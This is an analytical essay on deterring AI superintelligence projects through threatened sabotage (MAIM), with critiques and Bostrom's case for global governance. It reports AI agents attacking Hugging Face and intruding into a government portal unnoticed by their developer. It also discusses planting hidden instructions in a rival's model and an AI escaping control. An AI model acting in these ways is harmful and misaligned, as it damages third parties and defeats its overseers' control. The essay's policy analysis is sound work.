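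AI systems might carry out some of the inspections by examining the code at a site and reporting only whether the site was following the rules, which would let the builder keep its other secrets. This technology is still speculative. Joint off-switches would go beyond inspection by letting states shut down a dangerous project without attacking it. They would cause less damage than sabotage and leave less room for misunderstanding, but every state involved would have to trust its rivals not to use them to cripple ordinary AI services.

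The most counterintuitive measure is to avoid hardening data centres. A fortified project would look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and even rumours of one could frighten rivals into acting early. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if hardening made projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. A state that wanted to win a race would do the opposite. According to Delaney, supporters of an American race could recommend fortified data centres and a public commitment to retaliate severely against sabotage.

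The two treaties show that rivals can agree to remain vulnerable and to let each other observe their territory, but the United States left the missile treaty in 2002 and Open Skies in 2020. If a state left a similar agreement on AI and began to fortify its data centres, its rivals might have to decide how to respond before the work was finished.

### How MAIM differs from MAD

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
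| What a state threatens | The enemy's society | The rival's AI project |
| When it carries out the threat | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Why the other side holds back | It would suffer more than it gained | It would probably not get what it wanted |
| What remains afterwards | Two devastated countries | Two functioning countries, one with a damaged project |

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) deters mainly by denial, convincing a rival that its attempt at AI dominance will fail, whereas mutual assured destruction (MAD) deters mainly by punishment. Because MAIM does not depend on retaliation, it could work even in the AGI race that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes, where nobody can strike back at the winner.

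A little algebra shows why the difference matters. Let *V* be what a successful project is worth to the builder, allowing for the risk of losing control, and *C* what the project costs. Let *q* be the chance that rivals stop it. If failure costs the builder nothing beyond the money it has already spent, the project is worth starting only when

(1 − q)V > C

Suppose success is worth 1,000 and the project costs 100. The builder will then give up only if rivals have more than a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. If success is worth 10,000, that chance must exceed 99 per cent, so a larger prize requires more reliable sabotage to deter the builder.

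Now suppose that the builder also suffers a punishment *P* whenever its rivals stop the project. It gives up when

q > (V − C) / (V + P)

If success is worth 1,000, a 45 per cent chance of a punishment of 1,000 is enough to deter a state, and the chance needed falls to 9 per cent if the punishment is 9,000. An uncertain threat of sabotage may therefore not deter a state, even though an uncertain threat of nuclear retaliation can. At the top of MAIM's escalation ladder, a rival threatens things unrelated to AI, which adds some punishment but also brings back the danger of a wider war.

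A threat of denial is easier to believe than a threat of retaliation. A country that has already suffered a nuclear attack gains little by destroying its enemy in return, whereas a country that disables a rival's AI project gets what it wanted. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM does not require the victim to know who was responsible, because the risk of sabotage lowers the project's value no matter who the saboteur is. The saboteur also does not need an advanced AI project of its own. Russia, which is well behind in AI, might have more reason than China to sabotage an American project because it has less hope of catching up.

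MAD is most stable when an attacker cannot destroy the other side's weapons, whereas MAIM is most stable when a rival can sabotage the other side's AI project. An invulnerable submarine is reassuring because it is mainly useful for retaliation, but an invulnerable superintelligence project could be used to disarm everyone else.

MAIM would supplement MAD rather than replace it. Nuclear weapons would still deter nuclear attack, and MAIM would help preserve that deterrent by preventing any state from building an AI that could overcome it. Rivals would have to sabotage AI projects repeatedly, because a builder that loses a data centre still has its researchers and what they have learned, and can try again.

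### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

Deterrence is only one part of the strategy, because it does not work on a terrorist group with no data centres to lose. The second part is nonproliferation, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarizes as governments tracking AI chips to prevent smuggling, protecting the files that contain a trained model, and requiring developers to guard against misuse, such as attempts to make biological weapons. The third is competitiveness, which includes using AI in the armed forces and making chips at home in case China invades Taiwan. Nonproliferation is in tension with the advice against hardening, since better security keeps out foreign governments as well as criminals. Hendrycks responded on the podcast that security strong enough to stop a superpower would take many years and drive away much of the workforce, so companies are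 unlikely to achieve it. That may be true, but states would still have to decide how much security is enough to stop criminals without alarming rivals.

### The intended exit

MAIM is a way to gain time. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold back the most dangerous projects for "some years", until states can move to a system that relies more on verification. Hendrycks and colleagues want that system to lead eventually to superintelligence. They imagine a period in which ordinary AI makes countries richer and relations between the great powers improve. States would then begin an intelligence recursion together, slowly and under multilateral supervision, accepting very little risk and sharing the benefits on negotiated terms.

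Each condition addresses part of the original danger. Going slowly gives researchers time to learn whether they can control one generation of AI before it designs the next. Supervision by several states makes it harder for one of them to turn the project into a weapon, and sharing the benefits gives the others a reason not to sabotage it. If all the major powers gained the new capabilities together, none would face the large shift in power that drives preventive war in Powell's model.

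Hendrycks and colleagues describe this last stage only briefly, and it would be hard to negotiate. The participants would have to agree on who could stop the work, how much risk to accept and what to do if they disagreed about the evidence. Sharing the benefits also brings back the commitment problem, because a state that controlled the finished superintelligence could break its promises to the others. The other states would therefore need some control over the system while they were building it, since a claim on the profits would be worthless if nobody could enforce it.

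## Would the threat of sabotage deter a superintelligence project?

The threat of sabotage deters a builder only if the builder expects its rivals to notice the project, dare to attack it and succeed. Critics of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) doubt all three. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, MIRI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published critiques in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja, who replied that September, make a decent case that sabotage could slow a project down, but a weaker one that the threat would keep a determined government from starting.

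### What it would take to make a builder back down

An example with invented numbers shows how reliable the threat has to be. Suppose a state has a 0.3 chance of building a superintelligence that is worth 100 to it, and that it loses 20 if rivals sabotage the project. Let *m* be the chance that they do so successfully. On average, going ahead is worth

0.3 × 100 × (1 − m) − 20m = 30 − 50m

If the builder loses nothing by holding back, it proceeds as long as *m* is below 0.6. But holding back may let a rival win, and if that danger makes holding back worth −10, the builder proceeds as long as *m* is below 0.8. A state that fears losing the race is therefore harder to deter. The limit would fall back towards 0.6 if the builder believed that the same threat was restraining its rivals, so MAIM works better once both sides expect it to work.

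The rival has its own calculation. Suppose it sees a 0.3 risk that the project will cost it 100, and that an attack costs 5 and has a 0.5 chance of averting the danger. Before allowing for war, attacking is worth

0.5 × 0.3 × 100 − 5 = 10

If a war would cost 200, the rival should attack only if the chance of starting one is below 0.05.

Together, the two calculations weaken the case for MAIM. If an attack works half the time, *m* is 0.5 even when the builder is certain that the attack is coming. That is below both limits, so the builder goes ahead. The rival would need to be ready to attack twice to deter a builder that loses nothing by abstaining, since two independent attempts have a 0.75 chance of at least one success. It would need to be ready to attack three times to deter a builder that fears losing the race (a 0.875 chance), and each attempt brings another risk of war.

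### Can rivals see what a project is doing?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold says he thinks MAIM relies too heavily on things that are easy to count, such as chips and data centres, when better algorithms can matter as much. He describes two mistakes a government could make when watching a rival's AI industry. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China was about to pull ahead, when the chips were for a nationwide cloud service. Or it might miss a new model design that mattered much more than the chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than leading American ones. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

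Even good intelligence produces many false alarms when dangerous projects are rare. Suppose an agency watches 20 large AI projects, one of which is a bid for dominance. It has a 90 per cent chance of raising the alarm about the dangerous project and a 10 per cent chance of raising it about each harmless one. On average it will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so only about a third of its alarms will be right. For the rival in the example, this cuts the expected benefit of attacking after one alarm from 15 to just under 5, which is less than the cost of the attack, so a single alarm would not give it a reason to attack.

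Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they attribute the problem to superintelligence rather than to MAIM, because states would spy on each other and sometimes panic even if no one had proposed a deterrence policy. That is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that MAIM would deter anyone, because a builder that expects its rivals to be confused has less to fear from them.

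Proponents of deterrence by sabotage hope that states will use the threat of it to obtain inspections. MIRI argues that this is circular, because a state needs to know what its rival is doing before it can make a credible threat, and it needs the threat to find out. Espionage partly solves this problem, since it can give a government grounds to demand an inspection even without proof. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a rival that refused an inspection while fortifying its data centres would reveal its intentions. But a state with a harmless project might do both to protect its trade secrets, so a refusal is weaker evidence than they suggest.

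In 2026, OpenAI was twice slow to notice what its own systems had done. Its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI did not learn until August that its systems had intruded into an Australian government portal in June. Foreign spies reading the emails of OpenAI's managers could not have learned of either incident from those emails before OpenAI did.

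These incidents are better evidence about how AI agents behave than about the size or purpose of a project. A rival trying to detect an intelligence recursion would look for thousands of agents doing research on a great many chips, probably for months, which is easier to see than a three-day attack. The incidents matter more for the danger of losing control, because a developer that doesn't know its agents have escaped cannot warn anyone else.

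Spying also gives the builder a reason to hide its work, because the access that lets a rival monitor a model may also let it steal the model. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney (April 2025), says that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A rival that can steal models stays close behind the leader and has less need for sabotage. The leader can tighten its security to make theft harder, but this also leaves the rival less certain about what it is facing.

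In the AI Frontiers article, Arnold argues that China can spy on American laboratories more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones, although Chinese companies reveal a good deal by publishing their models. If he is right, MAIM would restrain the United States more than China, and the American government would have little reason to support it without inspections.

### Would a builder know where the red line is?

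A nuclear attack is a distinct event, whereas AI research becomes more automated gradually. A builder can use what strategists call salami slicing, taking many small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney ask which of these steps China is supposed to treat as grounds for an attack.

MIRI's critique adds that a developer may cross a line without intending to. Training a model to be good at programming will probably also make it better at AI research. Developers cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they can add to its abilities after training by giving it better tools. A foreign government has to judge those abilities from outside the company.

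Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their proposed red line, the start of an intelligence recursion, does not have to be precise to deter rivals. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and rivals have seemed reluctant to test the threshold. Delaney gives the similar example of Russian aircraft entering NATO airspace. Russia does not know precisely what would get one shot down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot one down.

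Vague lines can deter. Suppose a builder must take 20 steps to reach superintelligence, and each has a 5 per cent chance of provoking an attack that ends the project. The builder then has a 64 per cent chance of being stopped before it finishes. That is enough to deter a builder that loses nothing by abstaining, but not one that fears losing the race.

But a government will more likely decide on each of the 20 steps separately, often by leaving a company alone, and a 5 per cent risk will look acceptable each time. Ambiguity deters a planned bid for superintelligence much better than it deters an industry that drifts towards superintelligence. Drift seems the more likely danger in the United States, where private companies do most of the work and nobody in government has to approve the next model.

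The comparison with cyberattacks on infrastructure also has a limit. Everyone can see when a power grid fails, even if they argue about who caused it, but a rival may see nothing when AI systems go from doing 80 per cent of a company's research to doing 90 per cent. States could make up for this by talking. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend regular discussions in which each side explains how it would respond to particular developments. These would most help a builder that wanted to avoid provoking sabotage but did not know what would provoke it.

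### Could progress outrun the decision to attack?

A rival needs time to detect a recursion, decide what to do and carry out an attack. According to MIRI's critique, some people think a recursion could happen too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time. If it took less time, states could set an earlier red line with a wider margin of safety, though they would need more transparency to enforce it.

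A rival's time to respond depends mainly on how fast the recursion starts. In the earlier model, each doubling of AI capability takes three quarters as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, a rival that needs ten months to respond will attack just before the leader completes its second. If the first doubling takes one month, the same rival will be far too late, because in the model the leader passes any given level of capability within four months. Shortages of chips and the need for experiments would slow a real recursion, but the rival would not know by how much.

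Governments can speed up their response by preparing attacks in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology, and military cyber units already look for ways to disrupt it, as part of their job. But preparing an attack is much easier than getting permission to carry it out. A Chinese cyber unit can look for weaknesses in an American data centre before its government has decided anything about superintelligence. An attack would need approval from China's leaders, who would first have to believe that the danger was real.

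Rival states may not believe in time that superintelligence is coming. Delaney notes that more of the influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to it. If the doubters are wrong, China could monitor the right laboratories and still underestimate what they are building. Hendrycks and Khoja expect strategic thinking to catch up, as it did with nuclear weapons, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But the superpowers took about two decades after Hiroshima to build reasonably secure retaliatory forces, and states might not have that long once AI begins to automate AI research.

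A rival that fears acting too late may attack prematurely. In the AI Frontiers article, Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack if it seems close to superintelligence, and so considers attacking first. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, applied to data centres instead of missile silos. Planning and automation would let a rival respond faster, but would also leave less time to discover that an alarm was false. If recursive AI improvement takes years, a government can wait for better evidence. If it takes a few months, deterrence depends on leaders being willing to act on poor evidence, which is risky.

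### Could a builder scatter or protect its computers?

The most practical objection is that there may be too many targets to hit. Michael Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also restates the main points of *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a 2025 commentary on MAIM that he wrote with fellow RAND analysts Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. Wildeford and Delaney add that a builder could spread its training over many sites, move it after an attack, or put it underground.

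Hendrycks and Khoja reply that burying data centres, tightening security and securing a fragile chip supply would all take time and money that the builder needs for the race.

They are probably right about the present. A rival would need to hit only a few sites if only those could handle the largest training runs, and a builder can't disperse its chips quickly. But the time that protection takes deters a builder only while the race is close. A builder that is a year ahead can spend six months on security and still be ahead, and this is the builder that its rivals have most reason to fear. The fragile supply chain is also less of a weakness than it seems, because a blockade doesn't affect chips that the builder has already installed.

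A saboteur might do better to make the builder distrust its own AI. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden instructions into an American model during training, or claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to connect the model to its weapons or let it design new ones. Dispersing the data centres would not protect against this, and the saboteur would not have to destroy anything.

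Suppose such doubts halved the prize in the example from 100 to 50. A builder that loses nothing by abstaining would then back down once *m* passed 0.43 instead of 0.6, so a single attack with an even chance of success would deter it. A builder that fears losing the race would back down only once *m* passed 0.71, so it would still go ahead. Claiming sabotage would be much less effective if engineers learned to find hidden instructions reliably, or if the saboteur made the claim too often.

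The most destructive option on Delaney's list is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the United States. The electromagnetic pulse would ruin electronics over a wide area and wreck the power grid, and it might set AI back by years. A country that did this would start a nuclear war, which MAIM is meant to avoid.

### What has sabotage achieved?

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the best historical evidence, and they mostly caused delay. The Stuxnet worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It was one of the most sophisticated cyberattacks ever discovered, yet it probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges within its reach, according to MIRI. Iran replaced the broken machines and went on enriching uranium. That figure doesn't include the time engineers lost looking for the fault, so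 the delay may have been longer than it suggests.

An AI project that lost the same share of its chips would barely slow down. Suppose a training run needs 100 days with all the builder's chips, and that an attack destroys some of them before the run begins. If the remaining chips work just as well without the others, the run takes as long as this:

| Share of chips destroyed | Length of the run |
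|---|---|
| 11 per cent | 112 days |
| 50 per cent | 200 days |
| 90 per cent | 1,000 days |

An attack therefore has to destroy most of a builder's computing power to cause a long delay. Damaging the model itself would achieve little more, because developers monitor performance closely and save copies during training, so they would usually notice the damage and go back to an earlier copy.

Israel's air raid in June 1981 destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, but people still disagree about whether it slowed the country's nuclear weapons programme. Those who think the raid slowed it point out that Iraq lost its most promising way of making plutonium and had to turn to enriching uranium, which was slow and difficult. Those who think the raid backfired reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making a bomb, and that French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. In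 their view, the raid led Saddam Hussein to commit to a secret programme much larger than any Iraq had run before. Inspectors uncovered that programme after the 1991 Gulf War.

Both sides may be right, because the raid could have closed one route to a bomb while increasing Iraq's determination to find another. The second effect is the worrying one for AI. If an American company lost a data centre to Chinese sabotage, the US government might be eager to take over the company's work, protect it with soldiers and pay for it from the defence budget. China would then have helped create the national project it wanted to prevent.

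Recent attacks on data centres provide some evidence as well. In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare* reports that the outages disrupted banks and airports and that the Emirates' stock market closed for two days. Six months later, damaged sites in both countries were still offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war* reports, citing Bloomberg, that the United States and Israel also attacked Tehran data centres linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

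The strikes support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that drones can put a large commercial data centre out of action for months. They also support the critics, since Amazon's business survived the loss of some sites. But they are weak evidence about whether a state would dare to attack an AI project in peacetime, because the sites were ordinary cloud facilities, the war had already begun, and none of the Emirates, Bahrain and Iran had nuclear weapons.

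### Can delay deter?

A builder that expects sabotage only to delay its project may accept the delay. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from the RAND commentary that is hard to answer. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or suffers a successful attack, so it may as well go ahead and hope that no attack succeeds.

The objection is slightly too strong, because a builder that gives up early saves money and avoids the risk of escalation. In the example, it avoids a loss of 20 from sabotage. But 20 is small compared with a prize of 100, so the critics are right that the threat has to be very reliable.

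War games also suggest that the threat of sabotage may not deter a project. In tabletop exercises described in MIRI's critique, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. This slowed both countries' progress but never stopped AI development. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a related result with game theory. In its simplest model, the two countries would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. We can't predict from the exercises or the model what real leaders would do, but both describe a plausible world in which states constantly sabotage each other without deterring anyone.

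Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a state determined to have superintelligence. Such a state would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If its rivals reserved their worst threats for an intelligence recursion, it might choose a slower and safer method. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know what it intended, though Hendrycks and Khoja do not think any state would go that far.

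This is a good defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but the value of that time depends on what people do with it. If researchers need three more years to learn how to control superintelligence, a three-year delay could be decisive, but a six-month delay might only postpone the same disaster. If each attack delays a project by six months, a saboteur would need ten attacks to hold it back for five years. If each attack had a 5 per cent chance of starting a war, the limit in the example, the chance of at least one war would be 40 per cent. Even at 1 per cent per attack, it would be almost 10 per cent.

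### Could an attack start a war?

A country building superintelligence can threaten to retaliate against sabotage, so the would-be saboteur may be the one that backs down. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination later to the risk of nuclear war now. The United States could strengthen that preference by threatening massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects.

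Such a promise might not be believable either. Few Americans would want to risk their cities over a damaged data centre, especially if nobody had died and nobody could prove who was responsible. Covert sabotage is therefore a much more credible threat than a missile strike, but it is also less likely to cause a long delay. A builder could survive most of the attacks that a rival would dare to make. This, more than any doubt about red lines, makes MAIM look weak as a way to prevent a project altogether.

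Misunderstanding could also turn a limited attack into a large one. Delaney points out that AI data centres support the wider economy and the armed forces, so the victim may take an attack on them more seriously than the attacker intended. The RAND commentary predicted what Mazarr quotes as "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's research in near paranoia.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond, as they do on visibility, that the danger comes from the race itself and that MAIM would help contain it. They also reject the RAND commentary's description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive". They see the state that tries to dominate the others as the aggressor, and the threat to sabotage its project as self-defence.

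Who counts as the aggressor matters for diplomacy but probably not much for escalation, since each government would see itself as the one under attack. The argument about the alternative is better. If states are going to attack each other's projects, they should do it in the least dangerous way, and most of the measures in MAIM would help with that. But they may not attack at all. Mazarr observes that neither government seems to be thinking in these terms so far. According to most reports, Chinese experts see AI as a gradual competition in which using the technology widely matters as much as having the best model.

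If so, advocates of MAIM may have to spread the fear they want to manage. Delaney's list of policies for supporters of MAIM includes making China more aware of the risks of a race to superintelligence, and more worried about them. Yet such beliefs could also lead to war. Burdette and Demelash, who consider preventive war unlikely, find that the odds are highest when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think change will be rapid and the first state's lead will last. Clark (2025) notes in *Import AI 430* that telling leaders what powerful AI might do seems obviously right, but may make them more willing to attack.

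China's fear of an American superintelligence makes its threat of sabotage both more credible and more dangerous. If China does not expect such a system to overpower it, it has no reason to attack, so MAIM does not deter the United States. But if China is convinced that it will be overpowered, it may not stop at cyberattacks. MAIM works best when leaders are worried enough to sabotage a project but not enough to go to war over it. They might stay at that level of worry for years, but it would be hard to keep them there while AI was improving quickly.

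### Are protected projects safer than vulnerable ones?

Some RAND analysts recommend nearly the opposite of MAIM. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make an attack pointless by hiding, dispersing and defending their computers. He also wants better protection for the rest of society, from power grids to disaster services. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes preventing conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient.

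Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War by asking both sides to leave their most valuable AI projects exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja think criticisms based on such comparisons with nuclear deterrence are unhelpful.

Mazarr disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja mainly about how suddenly superintelligence would change the balance of power. He expects it to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. Even a brilliant scientific discovery has to go through testing and manufacturing before it gives anyone an advantage. If he is right, no single project can give a state dominance, and leaving a data centre vulnerable only invites attack. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that recursive AI self-improvement could leave every rival far behind, protecting the leading project from sabotage would remove the last chance to stop it.

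Restraint is another alternative that might help in either case. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. They point out that rivals who believed in such a threat might take extreme preventive action even if dominance was technically impossible. But promises of restraint face the commitment problem, because a state that had won could ignore them. Delaney mentions a possible solution, in which the United States would design its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a replacement without that safeguard. China would have to trust that the safeguard worked and that nobody had secretly removed it, and the United States might not want to constrain itself so tightly.

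A state could also defend the data centres that run its hospitals, banks and power grid, but leave its largest training sites exposed and open to inspection. An attack on a training site would then do less harm to the public, and the state's rivals would still have a way to stop a bid for dominance. But many chips can both train models and run them, so the rivals would need some way to know that the state was not secretly using the protected data centres for research it had given up at the exposed sites.

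## What does Bostrom's argument for global governance establish?

When states deter each other by threatening sabotage, each government judges what its rivals are building and decides whether to attack. Bostrom would take that decision away from individual governments. He argues that in a Type-2a world, where powerful actors have reasons to use a devastating technology, civilization needs a reliable way to make them cooperate. He explains well why weaker measures might fail, but says much less about how states could create an authority that could do this, or whether the world would be better off with it.

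### Why weaker measures might fail

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals and governing states. Stopping technological development would mean ending almost all inventive activity, and he thinks the resulting stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. A more realistic policy is "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can buy time, but it does not solve the problem if attackers still have the advantage once both kinds of technology are mature.

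Changing motives is more promising with a few states than with lone terrorists. If the United States and China felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do, neither would worry much about a first strike. But Bostrom thinks such a change would be hard to achieve.

Better policing does not help much, because a government with perfect control of its own territory can still attack another country. It might even make matters worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. One developer's caution also offers little protection, since a less careful rival may go ahead anyway.

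The remaining option is global governance, by which Bostrom means the ability to secure cooperation between states even when they have strong reasons to break an agreement or not sign one.

Bostrom argues for global governance by eliminating the alternatives, but he does not consider deterrence between states. He rejects deterrence as a general solution because some people would commit mass murder even if they were certain to be caught. That is a good reason not to rely on deterrence against individuals, but it applies less to governments, most of which want to survive.

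### Did the Cold War need a world government?

From the mid-1960s, each superpower could retaliate after a first strike, and neither attacked the other, although no institution could have forced them to keep the peace. This looks like a Type-2a danger that states brought under control without global governance.

Bostrom could answer that a state expecting devastating retaliation has no incentive to strike, so by his definition the vulnerability no longer existed. But that would concede that a technology can remove a vulnerability, since missile submarines provided much of the protection against a first strike that a world government would otherwise have had to provide.

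A better answer is that deterrence may have come close to failing. In an endnote, Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers were more likely to fight a nuclear war than avoid one. President Kennedy put the risk during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. But some scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, believe the danger was always very low.

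The absence of nuclear war does not settle whether deterrence was robust. Suppose someone initially thinks deterrence was equally likely to be robust, with a 99 per cent chance of lasting through the Cold War, or fragile, with a 50 per cent chance. Learning that it lasted should raise their confidence that it was robust from 50 per cent to only 66 per cent.

The Cold War therefore shows that global governance isn't necessary for every Type-2a danger, but it isn't evidence about a technology that makes retaliation impossible. Whether AI could do that depends on its ability to find submarines and mobile launchers, and finding them looks very difficult for now.

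Even secure nuclear forces would not protect anyone from an AI that escaped human control. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026), in *We’re all going to die?*, points out that such a system has no cities, population or industry to threaten. A threat to switch it off would deter it only if it foresaw the punishment and cared about its own survival. Global governance has a clearer advantage over nuclear deterrence here because it could stop a careless developer from building such a system.

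### Why the solution is "trivial"

Bostrom writes that with effective global governance, the solution "becomes trivial", because the governing institution can forbid states to use the technology destructively. In the nuclear case, it would order states to dismantle their weapons and would inspect those states as intrusively as necessary. It might also keep some nuclear weapons itself, in case a state secretly built new ones.

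This is trivial because Bostrom uses "effective" to mean that the institution can make states obey when their vital interests are at stake, so it only has to give the order. The hard part is creating the institution, and the incentives that make it necessary also make states reluctant to accept it.

Bostrom recognizes this difficulty. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He also mentions a success, the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But that agreement did not require any country to give up its means of defending itself.

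Agreement becomes much less likely as the number of states that have to agree grows. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states independently had a 90 per cent chance of accepting an institution that could overrule it, the chance that all nine would accept would be 39 per cent. For two states, it would be 81 per cent. A technology that only the United States and China could develop would therefore be easier to govern than one within reach of many countries, as long as those two countries could keep it from spreading.

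Creating the institution could also provoke a conflict. An authority strong enough to overrule the United States and China would shift a great deal of power, and a government that expected to lose from the shift might prefer to fight while it still could. This is Powell's commitment problem again, since nobody could guarantee that the new authority would keep the promises that persuaded states to join.

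Bostrom's strongest practical point is that the danger may become obvious too late for states to negotiate protection against it. International negotiations can take decades, and by the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind. He therefore wants states to build stronger ways of resolving disputes while relations are fairly peaceful. The drawback is that they would have to give up some independence before they had good evidence that it was necessary.

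### How much does Bostrom claim?

Bostrom claims to offer only a "pro tanto" reason for stronger global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages, which he considers well known, and does not say whether such governance would be desirable overall. He considers the reason's strength roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

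A simple calculation shows how much this leaves open. Let *v* be the probability that the world is vulnerable, *r* the share of the danger that governance would remove, and *D* the harm from the devastation of civilization. Let *t* be the amount by which governance raises the chance of a lasting tyranny, and *T* the harm from that tyranny. Leaving aside other costs and benefits, governance is worth having when

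v × r × D > t × T

Suppose *v* is 20 per cent, *r* is 50 per cent, *t* is 5 per cent, and *D* and *T* are both 100. The expected benefit is 10 and the expected harm is 5, so governance is worth having. If *v* is only 5 per cent, the benefit falls to 2.5 and the conclusion reverses. With *v* at 20 per cent, the conclusion would also reverse if permanent tyranny were more than twice as bad as devastation. That view is defensible because a civilization that lost 15 per cent of its population might recover.

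People disagree widely about *v*. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) describes a rough opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technologies that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely, even without better policing or governance. Nielsen implicitly believed this for most of his life but now takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously. He sees a range of positions between the two.

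The institution Bostrom has in mind would need to prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction, control the development and use of the most dangerous technologies, and manage the worst environmental and other shared problems. It would not need to make states cooperate on anything else.

An international authority governing AI would not necessarily have to monitor everyone. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI looks for suspicious behaviour. He estimates that this would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. But the idea is mainly a response to Type-1 vulnerabilities, where a few individuals could cause mass destruction. The authority could concentrate on enormous data centres if superintelligence continued to require them,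 but the case for mass surveillance would be much stronger if a small group could build superintelligence on ordinary computers.

### Could one superpower supply the governance?

Bostrom's argument does not require a democratic world institution, or even an international one. He writes that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. He accepts that the means might not be fully legitimate.

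This brings Bostrom close to supporters of a national race for superintelligence. Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to win a decisive advantage. With that advantage, the United States could forbid everyone else to build dangerous AI, so a supporter of the race could present it as the quickest route to global governance. Bostrom observes that a dominant power might act faster than states that have to negotiate, but he adds that a world with such a power would presumably already have a weak form of global governance.

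The difference is that Bostrom is describing a situation that would be stable once it existed. He does not recommend trying to bring it about, and the attempt could cause the disaster that governance is meant to prevent. Suppose that without a dominant power the world has a 30 per cent chance of devastation, and that a dominant power would remove this danger completely. A bid for dominance has a 20 per cent chance of ending in a devastating war or loss of control. If it avoids both, it has an even chance of success, and failure leaves the original danger in place. The total risk is then

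0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.32

The bid makes devastation slightly more likely, even though success would make the world perfectly safe. If the bid carried only a 10 per cent risk, the total risk would fall to about 24 per cent, and the bid would make devastation less likely. Bostrom's argument therefore gives a reason to want what a successful bid would achieve, but whether to make one depends on how dangerous the race would be.

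### What if superintelligence creates the superpower?

A state that built superintelligence first might be able to disarm all its rivals and keep its lead permanently. If it did, the semi-anarchic default condition would end, because the winner could enforce whatever rules it liked. Global governance would then be a result of the technology and could not have protected anyone during the race.

Bostrom's argument still applies to the race itself, since he wants governance that can regulate development races. But the institution would have to exist before anyone won and be able to stop the leader. For nuclear weapons, he suggests the institution could keep its own arsenal. The equivalent for AI might be to give the institution the most capable AI system, but its members would then have to worry about how the institution would use it.

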